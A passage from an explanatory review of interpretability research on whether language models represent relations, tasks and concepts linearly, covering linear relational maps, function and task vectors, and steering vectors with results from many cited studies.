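If the map works for capitals and fails for CEOs, something other than the network's general form must determine which relations are linear. The theories based on word statistics suggest looking at the training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subjects and objects of 24 factual relations occurred together in the training data of OLMo, a family of fully open models. Across relations, this count correlated at 0.82 with the success rate of the edits described above. The correlation was 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the objects.

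The edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose subjects and objects had occurred together at least about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Relations above the threshold also had good linear maps in OLMo checkpoints from partway through training, even early ones, so the count seems to matter more than the stage of training.

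Good linear maps and accurate answers usually go together, but not always. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits succeeded for only 44%. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. At one point in training, edits succeeded for 65% of foods and their countries of origin, while the model's accuracy was only 42%. Merullo, Smith and colleagues make no causal claim, because supporting one would require training new models on altered data.

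The method used to look for linearity also matters. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) studied questions about whole sentences: their language, their tense, whether they are subjective and whether they are true. They trained a linear probe to predict, from the hidden state for the sentence alone, the probabilities the model gives to each answer when it also sees the question. The property this tests is close to the one that, according to Marconato and colleagues, either all models with the same outputs have or none do.

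In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the probes matched the models' answers well on tense and truth, with scores above 0.90 out of 1. On language, the probe scored 0.98 in Llama but only 0.62 in Gemma. Maps built from Jacobians came close to the probes only on truth. A failure of the Jacobian method is therefore weak evidence that a relation isn't linear, though the probes had the advantage of thousands of training sentences, while the Jacobian maps used only a handful. The questions were also easy in that each had between 2 and 20 possible answers. These results therefore don't explain the CEO case, where a probe would need a separate direction for each of hundreds of names.

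Linearity also depends on the layer. In Llama, probes could detect language and tense in the early layers, but for subjectivity and truth, they agreed most with the model's answers in the middle layers. Hernandez and colleagues found that a linear map from athletes to their sports worked well from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, then abruptly got worse. They suggest that later layers discard facts about the current word to make room for predicting the next one. Consistent with this, the drop disappeared when they changed the prompt so that the sport came immediately after the athlete's name.

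The wording of the question usually matters less. Across four ways of asking for a capital, faithfulness ranged only from 84% to 87%. But when Valer and colleagues asked in Spanish or Italian what language a sentence was in, the probe's scores for Gemma were on average 12.5 points lower than when they asked in English or Chinese. Gemma's results on truth also depended on whether the possible answers were "True" and "False" or "Yes" and "No", particularly in the early layers, while Llama's hardly changed.

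### How readily a subject evokes the answer

The most recent explanation focuses on the subject instead of the relation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could predict a relation's faithfulness without using the relation. They gave OLMo-3-7B prompts of the form "Poland is known for" and averaged the Jacobian over several subjects of the same type, such as countries. Multiplying one country's hidden state by this average Jacobian gives a ranking of tokens that the model associates with that country. The researchers then checked how high the model's answer to a specific question, such as what the country's capital is, appeared in that ranking.

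Over 28 relations, the typical rank of the answer predicted faithfulness with a rank correlation of ρ = 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two put the relations in exactly the same order. Seven of the relations show both the pattern and its exceptions:

| Relation | Faithfulness | Typical rank of the answer | Subjects per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete → sport | 95% | 17 | 63.6 |
| Landmark → continent | 92% | 270 | 189.4 |
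| Country → capital | 88% | 7 | 1.0 |
| Person → university | 59% | 24,000 | 1.3 |
| Country → currency | 40% | 31,000 | 1.3 |
| Person → mother | 7% | 15,000 | 1.0 |
| Company → CEO | 5% | 32,000 | 1.0 |

A country's name is more strongly associated with its capital than a person's name usually is with their mother. On this account, the map for capitals works because the subject's state already contains the answer in a prominent form, leaving later layers little to compute. In the other six models tested, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69. Joint frequency in the training data, the measure closest to that of Merullo, Smith and colleagues, predicted faithfulness less well in OLMo-3-7B, at 0.46. Both explanations rest on correlations, and they are compatible because frequent mentions of a country with its capital probably strengthen the association.

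The number of possible answers explains some of the exceptions. Landmarks aren't strongly associated with their continents, but the map can still be right because there are only a few continents to choose from. It has more difficulty with mothers and CEOs, because there are hundreds of possible answers and each belongs to about one subject. Hernandez and colleagues had also noticed that the worst results came from relations whose answers are names of people or companies.

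Universities look moderately linear only because the scoring counts just the first token of each answer. For 54 of the 91 people in the list, the model's first token was "University", so a map that always returned "University" would agree with the model 59% of the time, which matches the reported figure. Subject names can also be ambiguous. The model apparently associated the star "rho01 Cnc" with machine tools, because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. This may partly explain why stars and constellations do badly, in addition to their rarity.

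Rohweder and colleagues also examined the parts of each linear map, which is the sum of a constant vector for the relation and a matrix applied to the subject. The constant acts somewhat like a word2vec offset. For 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, such as Turkey and Australia, they combined the constant for "capital" with the matrix for "largest city". This hybrid gave the right capital for 12 countries, as many as the original capital map. The reverse combination gave the right largest city for 8, down from 12 with the original map. The constants alone gave no correct answers, so the matrix supplies the country while the constant largely determines which fact about it the map produces. Swapping the matrices for athletes' sports and playing positions also reduced accuracy very little.

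To that extent, a relation acts as a vector that the model adds once a matrix has converted the subject's state into a suitable form. But capitals and largest cities are similar relations, and the answers to both are cities. When Rohweder and colleagues instead used a matrix from a prompt about currencies, the number of correct capitals fell from 12 to 6.

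## Are function vectors and task vectors a kind of analogy offset?

In Rohweder and colleagues' experiments, a constant vector largely determined which fact about a country a linear map produced. Language models also seem to build vectors of this kind when a prompt shows them examples of a task. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will usually write "dirty" without being told the task or having its weights changed, which researchers call in-context learning. In 2023, two groups found that a single vector can stand in for the examples. When they took the vector from prompts about opposites and put it into a prompt containing only "clean →", the model often answered as if it had seen the examples, which looks a lot like word2vec arithmetic.

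### From attention heads to a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the last token, where the model produces its answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task correctly, record what each head adds to the residual stream at the last token, and average these outputs for each head.
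2. Shuffle the labels, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", so that the examples no longer show a rule.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, but replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Repeat this for every head and average the results over many tasks.
4. Take the heads with the largest effects and sum their average outputs for the task of interest. The sum is that task's function vector.

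The selected heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 heads in the largest LLaMA-2 model, which has 70 billion parameters.

The researchers tested a function vector by adding it to the hidden state of the last token about a third of the way through the layers. On six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and plurals, GPT-J answered 5.5% of questions correctly without examples, and adding the vector raised this to 57.5%. The large LLaMA-2 model went from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer with ten examples, so they measure how much of the examples' effect the vector reproduces. On 34 other tasks, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for LLaMA-2. Adding the average of the whole hidden state instead raised GPT-J's accuracy only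 to 9.5%, so selecting heads made a big difference.

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J normally mentioned tulips and windmills, but with the capitals vector it mentioned Amsterdam. Across countries, the vector raised the share of continuations that named the capital from 7.4% to 72.4%.

This shows that the output of these heads can trigger a task, but not that models depend on it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) therefore disabled the heads in 12 models by replacing their outputs with an average over many tasks. Accuracy with ten examples fell substantially, especially in larger models. They also disabled induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as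 little as disabling random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed intact.

### Replacing a state instead of adding to it

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Their task vector is the complete hidden state at the last arrow of a prompt with examples, taken from a middle layer. They end this prompt with a dummy query, such as "plum →", so that the vector doesn't include information about the real query. They then run the model on "corn →" alone and replace the hidden state at the arrow with the task vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the examples gave, compared with 10 to 20% for the short prompts without the replacement.

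A task vector can override the examples in a prompt. In one test, the prompt showed verbs with their past tenses, but Hendel and colleagues inserted the task vector for the -ing form. The model gave the -ing form 95% of the time.

The stored state comes from a prompt about plums, so it contains nothing about corn. In word2vec, the arithmetic starts from the word's vector, but here the later layers have to retrieve "corn" from its own position. The task vector could still act as an offset if an attention head added "corn" to it in the residual stream and the sum pointed to "yellow".

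### Why a word offset is not enough

Todd and colleagues give three arguments that function vectors are not word offsets. One, which already ruled out analogy arithmetic for opposites, is that an offset that worked in both directions would have to equal its own negative. The same reasoning rules out an offset for any relation that leads back to its starting point, as the days of the week do. Yet GPT-J's antonym vector gives the right answer 48.2% of the time.

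This argument concerns word vectors, while a function vector changes the scores of possible next tokens. The argument also applies to those scores if the model would just repeat the question word without the vector. A fixed addition to the final hidden state shifts each token's score by the same amount in every text. To produce the antonyms, it would have to raise "small" more than "big" when the question word is "big", and "big" more than "small" when it is "small", which is impossible. But if the model already ranks "small" above "big" after "big", and only some irrelevant token is ahead of both, a fixed vector that favours adjectives could be enough. So the antonym result is decisive only for words that the model would otherwise repeat. GPT-J did usually repeat the question word when asked, without examples, for the item after the last one in a list, such as "December".

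The changes in individual probabilities are more direct evidence. After "South Africa", the capitals vector increased the log-probability of the first token of "Pretoria" by 4.7, the largest increase for any token. The increase for "London" was only 1.3. After "Syria", the largest increase was 4.9, for "Damascus". A fixed change to the final scores would have produced the largest increase for the same token in both texts.

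Another argument is based on the words Todd and colleagues decoded from function vectors with the logit lens. The capitals vector decodes to Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, and the plural vector to plural nouns, as expected of offsets toward a class of words. To test whether promoting these words explains the vectors' effect, they built new vectors that gave the top 100 decoded words the same relative probabilities as the originals did. Accuracy with the rebuilt vectors was only 4.8% for both antonyms and English-to-French translation, compared with 44.7% for the original English-to-French vector. The rebuilt capitals vector still reached 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the original, so much of the effect for capitals could come from an offset toward capital cities in general.

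Matching all 50,000 tokens instead of 100 brought antonyms back to 39.6% and French to 42.0%. This is weak evidence for an offset, because that many scores nearly determine the direction of a vector of a few thousand numbers. The rebuilt vector may work simply because it is close to the original.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, describe two kinds of attention head whose different effects would explain why the possible answers matter but aren't sufficient. In classification tasks, some heads move the hidden state toward the subspace that contains all the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative". Others rotate it within that subspace toward the right label. They argue that task vectors work largely because they restore the first effect, which is missing when the prompt has no examples.

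The remaining argument is that function vectors lose their effect at depths where an offset toward the answer should still work. They work best in early and middle layers, and their effect drops to almost nothing about two-thirds of the way through the model, while the late-layer updates found by Merullo and colleagues still work near the output. But some of the drop may come from how function vectors are inserted. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, found that task vectors, which replace the hidden state, tended to work better in later layers than function vectors, which are added to it. They suggest that replacement erases the results of earlier layers, while addition keeps them. If so, a function vector could fail in a late layer because it has to outweigh an answer the model has already computed.

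### How adding a constant can switch on a function

A small circuit shows how a constant vector can do what no word offset can. Suppose that the hidden state has two entries. One is x, a number from −1 to 1 that represents a word's position on a scale from small to big. The other is a switch, s, which is normally 0. The next layer uses relu, a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. It computes

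g = relu(x + s − 1) − relu(−x + s − 1)

and the output is x − 2g. When s is 0, neither x − 1 nor −x − 1 can be positive, so g is 0 and the output is x. When s is 1, g is relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x, so the output is x − 2x = −x. Adding the vector (0, 1) to the hidden state therefore turns 0.8 into −0.8 and −0.8 into 0.8. No number added to x could do both.

The circuit behaves like a function vector in other ways too. If the output depends on s only through g, adding (0, 1) after this layer has no effect, and decoding (0, 1) directly doesn't show which words the model will produce. The effect also isn't proportional to the size of the addition. If s is 0.5, an x of 0.3 doesn't change, while an x of 0.8 becomes 0.2. If s is 2, the output is −3x.

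Still, (0, 1) is a direction in the space of hidden states, and it is an offset between a state in which the model reverses a meaning and one in which it doesn't. Some researchers compute function vectors this way. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, takes the average hidden state for prompts with examples and subtracts the average for prompts without them. A function vector can therefore be an offset between prompts even when the words it relates have no constant offset.

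### A parallelogram of tasks

If function vectors represent tasks as word2vec vectors represent words, there should be analogies between tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to copy the last (France), and a third is to give the capital of the first (Rome). From these three function vectors, they computed one for a fourth task, which is to give the capital of the last item (Paris):

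Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

This has the same form as king − man + woman. It assumes that the offset from "first" to "last" is the same whether the model has to copy the item or name its capital. They did the same for seven other tasks and compared each composed vector with one extracted directly from examples of the task. These accuracies cover all questions, including those that the model got wrong with examples:

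| Task, applied to the last item | GPT-J, direct | GPT-J, composed | LLaMA-2 13B, direct | LLaMA-2 13B, composed | LLaMA-2 70B, direct | LLaMA-2 70B, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 15% | 60% | 73% | 37% | 91% | 94% |
| Antonym | 2% | 7% | 26% | 17% | 43% | 47% |
| French translation | 16% | 6% | 32% | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| Past tense | 18% | 29% | 22% | 24% | 93% | 94% |
| Plural | 28% | 29% | 43% | 53% | 69% | 69% |
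| Capitalised word | 64% | 76% | 63% | 70% | 93% | 95% |
| Capitalised first letter | 76% | 95% | 89% | 89% | 60% | 68% |
| Product's company | 30% | 41% | 44% | 60% | 34% | 34% |

In the largest model, the composed vector did at least as well as the direct one on all eight tasks. In GPT-J, the composed vector for capitals was more accurate than putting ten examples in the prompt, which gave 32% accuracy. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, composition halved the accuracy on capitals, and it made French translation worse in both smaller models. The largest model translated the last word correctly 84% of the time with examples in the prompt, but at most 17% of the time with either vector.

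This test avoids the main weakness of the word2vec tests, since the model chooses from its whole vocabulary and no rule excludes the input words. But it measures an effect on behaviour, and two vectors can have the same effect without being equal, so similar accuracies don't prove that the four vectors form a parallelogram. A stricter comparison would also test each component alone, as Linzen's baselines did for word analogies. The successes may depend on the tasks having two parts that a model can handle separately. Todd and colleagues suggest that one mechanism finds the right item in the list and another transforms it.

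Function vectors are also roughly additive across the examples in a prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted a vector for each example by preventing the last token from attending to the other examples. In Gemma-2-2B, a weighted sum of these vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the function vector of the whole prompt, and inserting the sum reproduced most of that vector's effect. Some additivity is expected, because an attention head's output is always a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. The weights depend on the context. When two-thirds of the examples fitted more than one task, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones, and this difference grew when later examples could use information from earlier ones.

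### Mappings that one vector does not carry

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on task vectors from a simplified transformer. In this model, a task vector acts like a single example that blends all the examples in the prompt. If the blended example pairs the input a with the output b, the model's answer to any query can only be a multiple of b, with a size that depends on how similar the query is to a.

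Suppose this map turns x into y and y into x. Every output is a multiple of b, so x and y both are, and y = cx for some number c. Applying the map to y then gives c²x. This must equal x, so c is 1 or −1. The map can copy a vector or reverse its sign, but it can't swap two arbitrary vectors.

To test this in LLaMA-7B, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their opposites. For example, in the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to switch the case of whatever letter it is given. It got 100% with ten examples in the prompt but only 55% with a task vector, although task vectors for each direction alone got 91% and 99%. With the combined task's vector, the model could still produce the right letter but mixed up the cases. When it had to turn singulars into plurals and plurals into singulars, it got 76% with examples and 51% with a task vector.

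Antonyms also work in both directions, but the task vector did much better on them, scoring 73% compared with 83% for the examples. Dong and colleagues explain this as the case where y = −x. That would require opposites to have opposite vectors, which is doubtful, since Park found a positive cosine between the vectors for joy and sadness in a model's unembeddings. The toy circuit suggests another explanation. A single vector can switch on any function for which the model already has a circuit, and a model is more likely to have learned a circuit for opposites than for changing the case of any letter. For an unusual mixture of tasks, the model may need to use the examples themselves.

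Other tasks also seem to need more than one vector. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied 14 simple tasks in Google's Gemma 3 models. Task vectors improved with more examples on 12 of them. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a short list. Even with 32 examples, the vectors for these two tasks recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave.

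Yanaka and Yamamoto found a similar gap in the understanding of negation. One task was to find the negating word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often", and another was to find the words it applies to. Vectors for the first task reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Vectors for the second reached between 0 and 50%, even though the test included only sentences that the models got right when given ten examples.

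Task vectors don't always form. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on numerical problems, such as predicting y from x after seeing other pairs that follow the same linear rule. Whether a usable task vector formed depended on the prompt format, and in deeper models the task information seemed to spread across layers. In a three-layer model, inserting the vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions. Giving the model examples instead still worked somewhat better.

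These small models were not trained on words, so their task vectors can't come from the word co-occurrences that produce offsets in word2vec. This weakens the case that task vectors and word2vec offsets have a common origin. A transformer can form task vectors simply because it has to infer a rule from examples and then apply it.

### Triggering a task and representing a relation

The antonym vector makes a model produce opposites, but it may not be the model's concept of oppositeness, because function vectors can depend on the format of the prompts they are extracted from. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations from open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice prompts. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal.

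They then inserted antonym vectors into an English prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with the query "salty". In Llama-3.1-70B, the vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts mostly made the beginnings of French words more likely, and the one from multiple-choice prompts made an opening bracket more likely. So these vectors encode the form of the answer as well as the relation. Todd and colleagues had found that function vectors work across 20 prompt templates, but those templates varied only the wording and punctuation around the example pairs.

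Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs are similar when two prompts share a relation, even if their formats differ. In Llama-3.1-70B, none of the top 20 heads by this measure were among the 20 with the largest causal effects. Adding up the outputs of the format-independent heads gave vectors that favoured "sweet" regardless of the format they came from. These vectors represented the relation more consistently than those built from the causal heads, but their effects were usually smaller, and they did very little in prompts without examples.

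A direction that identifies the task may not make the model perform it. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which of the 14 tasks a prompt demonstrated, and the probes succeeded at tokens throughout the prompt. But inserting the hidden states from most of those tokens into a new prompt didn't make the model perform the task. The main exception was the state at the colon just before the answer.

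Nadaf reports the reverse case, in which a vector works although the answer is hard to read from the model's hidden states. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in six models, using the logit lens to look for the right answer in hidden states from prompts without examples. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, the function vector raised accuracy above 10%, but the right answer was among the lens's top ten tokens less than 10% of the time at every layer. A non-linear probe could find the answer in five of these ten cases. Even vectors that produced more than 90% accuracy decoded to incoherent lists of words, unlike many of those that Todd and colleagues had extracted from selected heads.

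Nadaf concludes that the results challenge the assumption that steering works through linearly decodable subspaces. But the logit lens checks only the directions that correspond to output tokens, and it tests whether the answer can be decoded, not the task. It would also miss the switch in the toy circuit, which a linear probe could decode perfectly. The results are evidence that function vectors don't simply point toward their answers, but they leave open whether models encode the task itself linearly.

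When adding a function vector works, it shows that the later layers perform a different task in response to that direction, at that position and in that kind of prompt. This supports the idea that the model linearly represents which task to perform. It doesn't show that the inputs and answers differ by a constant offset, which is impossible for antonyms.

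## What does successful steering show about how a concept is represented?

Function vectors make a model perform a task. Researchers also use steering vectors to change properties of the model's text, such as its sentiment, style or truthfulness. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) cites king − man + woman as early support for the linear representation hypothesis. It argues that steering could not work well unless models encoded such properties roughly linearly. If so, every success with steering would be evidence for the hypothesis.

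### How to make a steering vector

The simplest way to build a steering vector needs only one pair of texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how Turner and colleagues subtracted the hidden state for "Hate" from the one for "Love" and used the difference to make a model's text more positive.

A more common method, contrastive activation addition, averages over hundreds of pairs. One dataset concerns a preference for small immediate rewards. A typical question offers $10 now or $100 in a week, with the options labelled A and B in random order. Researchers append the impatient answer to the question, record the hidden state h⁺ at the answer's letter in a middle layer, and then do the same with the patient answer to get h⁻. The steering vector is the average difference over n questions:

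v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steer the model on a new question by replacing the hidden state h with h + λv, where v is the steering vector and λ sets the strength. They tried every layer on separate data and found that nearly the same layer worked best for many datasets, so they used layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-chat and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14b-chat throughout. They then tested seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

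The vector v is an averaged offset, like those that Drozd and colleagues computed from word2vec pairs, but between texts instead of words. Steering adds v partway through the model's computation, so the remaining layers determine its effect, whereas the word2vec test only involves finding the nearest word.

The pairing of the texts doesn't affect the steering vector v, because an average of differences equals the difference of the averages. If the pairs were shuffled, so that the patient answer to one question was subtracted from the impatient answer to another, v would be the same. A steering vector therefore resembles the general direction from countries to capitals rather than the specific offset from France to Paris.

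### What linearity predicts

If a model represents a concept as one direction and its later layers use that direction in the same way in every text, the effect of steering should grow steadily with λ, have the intended sign for most inputs, and carry over to new contexts. Steering should also leave unrelated concepts unchanged, as the intervention claim of Park, Choe and Veitch requires. Steady growth and a consistent sign are informative only for earlier layers, because at the final layer they would follow almost automatically from the dot product with the unembeddings.

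The easiest prediction to satisfy is that the effect grows steadily with steering strength. Tan and colleagues measured the log-odds of the target answer at each strength, fitted a line, and used its slope to measure success. But they point out that local linearity is weak evidence, since any smooth function looks linear over a small enough range.

Over a wide range of strengths, the effect of stronger steering depends on the layer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 strengths in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. In later layers, stronger steering generally made the concept more prominent in the text. In earlier layers, it did so only up to a point, after which the concept became less prominent.

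### Inputs that move the wrong way

Earlier studies had mostly reported the average effects of steering. Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs in 40 datasets and found that the effect varied widely within every dataset. In several, steering made the target answer less likely for almost half of the inputs.

A vector that pushes the model toward an answer letter instead of a behaviour would produce this pattern. If v raises the score of B, it makes the impatient answer more likely when that answer is B and less likely when it is A. Tan and colleagues found that models were easier to steer toward one letter, or toward "Yes" or "No", even though the training pairs were balanced. The favoured option differed between datasets. In some datasets this bias explained much of the variation between inputs, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

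For the same reason, success on these questions is better evidence than success in steering sentiment. A vector that raises the scores of "wonderful" and "delightful" after every text would make reviews more positive even if it had nothing to do with how the model represents sentiment. But changing the letters' scores by fixed amounts cannot consistently favour the impatient answer when the letters are in random order, so the later layers have to combine the vector with the question's information about each option.

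Braun examined 36 of the datasets in Llama-2-7b-chat, using 250 pairs to make each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts didn't solve the problem. None of the seven prompt types was consistently better than the others, and the same datasets tended to be hard to steer with all of them.

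### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun found two geometric predictors of steering success. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector v and the difference in hidden states for each training pair. The other is separability, how far apart the two groups of hidden states lie along v compared with the spread within each group. Higher values of either were associated with larger steering effects and fewer cases where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

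Steering results can be roughly compared with word2vec by how closely the differences within a dataset agree in direction. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, because they pointed in different directions and largely cancelled out when averaged. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, the average cosine between two of them is about (1/2)² = 0.25 in the most steerable datasets and below (1/4)² ≈ 0.06 in the least steerable. The corresponding figures for word2vec offsets were 0.295 for inflections and 0.031 for lexical relations. So even behaviours that respond well to steering seem to have a modest shared component and a larger one specific to each pair.

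*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tests such predictors in six models, using 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with the steering slope was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance in the slope. Adjusting for differences between layers lowered the correlation to 0.74. Directional agreement did nearly as well, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.82 in individual models.

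Part of the relationship may come from the length of the vectors. Braun adds each vector without rescaling it, so when the differences cancel, v is short and its effect is weak. But length alone wouldn't explain why more inputs move in the wrong direction.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what the ratio detects by building artificial hidden states from a known concept direction and many interfering features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely v matched the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of interfering features active at once. This suggests that steering often fails because v is a poor estimate of the true direction. However, they built a true direction into the simulation, so it can't show whether steering fails in a real model because the direction is badly estimated or because none exists.

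### New contexts and side effects

Tan and colleagues tested transfer by making vectors from plain questions and applying them when the prompt also told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer in the original setting generally remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steering was weaker on average in the new settings, especially in Qwen. It also transferred less well when the added instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is a practical problem because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

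These results support some transfer, but the test kept the multiple-choice format. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so a change of format may be a harder test. A steering method that works on one model also may not work as well on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested function vectors, task vectors and another steering method on up to 36 models and found that effectiveness varied substantially.

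The prediction about unrelated concepts is least accurate at high steering strengths. In Wu and colleagues' tests, every increase in strength made the answers less relevant to the user's instructions, whatever the steering method. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measured how much steering changed a model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. The amount of unwanted change for a given benefit depended heavily on the layer. For arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, the ratio of benefit to unwanted change was 0.84 at the layer Billa's method recommended and 0.094 at the middle layer.

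### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench compares steering with other ways of getting a model to write about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Across 500 concepts, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the test instructions and reported results on the other half. They also tested how well each method detected the concept in a text.

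| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small set of additional weights. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and researchers steer models with the dictionary vectors.

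Prompting's lead matters to anyone choosing a method, but it is weak evidence about how models represent concepts, because a prompt may well act through the same directions while letting the model adjust their strength from word to word. Comparing the vectors is more informative. The linear probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the probe's steering score was less than half the mean difference's. This fits Yao and colleagues' argument that probe weights and displacements are different kinds of object.

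ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a vector, yet it scored more than twice as high as the mean difference. So in many of the cases where the mean difference failed, a different vector might have worked. Sparse autoencoders may also have done badly because of how Wu and colleagues chose among the dictionary vectors. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised method to select and label the vectors, and got close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark.

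### Curved paths

Adding λv moves a hidden state along a straight line, which may leave the region where natural states lie. Suppose the states for a range of personas lie on a circle of radius 1, with one persona at (1, 0) and another at (−0.5, 0.87). The midpoint between them is (0.25, 0.43), which is only 0.5 from the centre, so no natural state lies there. Testing only the two endpoints would not reveal this, because adding the full vector between them to the first state gives the second.

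*PersonaManifold* (2026) reports this problem in language models. For some pairs of personas, the straight path crossed regions without natural states, and the model behaved incoherently there. For other pairs, the straight path nearly coincided with a curved path through natural states. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested the effect of curvature using artificial data on spheres. Curved steering did better than straight steering when curvature was high, and the gap widened at greater steering strengths, as straight steering pushed points further from the surface.

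Steering along a curved path can also make the model's behaviour change more naturally. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval et al., 2026) treats straight-line steering as a special case of following the shortest path under a chosen measure of distance. Its method reliably led the model to the target answer on four arithmetic tasks. When there were few possible answers, the model's intermediate behaviour was also more natural than with the comparison methods.

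*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared paths fitted to natural hidden states with paths chosen to make the model's outputs change naturally, and the two were approximately the same. This agreement suggests that the curvature of the paths affects what the later layers compute, and that following a curve is not just a better way of choosing steering vectors. Straight-line steering can still work over short distances, because a short piece of a curve is almost straight.

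### From control to representation

Adding a small steering vector v to the hidden state changes an output score by approximately g · v, where each entry of g is the score's sensitivity to the corresponding entry of the hidden state. Any vector with a positive dot product with g therefore raises the score. If g is (1, 0), for example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) raise it by the same amount, even though they are orthogonal. This matters in practice. In Braun's results, vectors for the same behaviour from different types of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed on the same datasets, and two nearly orthogonal vectors can't both be the model's single direction for a behaviour.

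Steering with a larger vector is harder to interpret because the later layers are non-linear. The vector may switch on a computation, as in the toy circuit for function vectors, or produce a hidden state unlike any in training. The desired output could then come from a process that the model never uses on ordinary text.

A vector can also work by promoting particular words. Billa applied the logit lens to 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as continents. The lens's best accuracy at any layer predicted how much steering could raise the probability of a target token, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Billa's explanation is that steering works when v points toward the target token's unembedding. Since success here means making one token more likely, such a vector would score well even if the model represented the concept in some other way. But Nadaf found function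 vectors that worked even though the lens could not decode the answer at any layer, so this relationship does not hold for all vectors.

Several controls can narrow down the explanation when steering succeeds:

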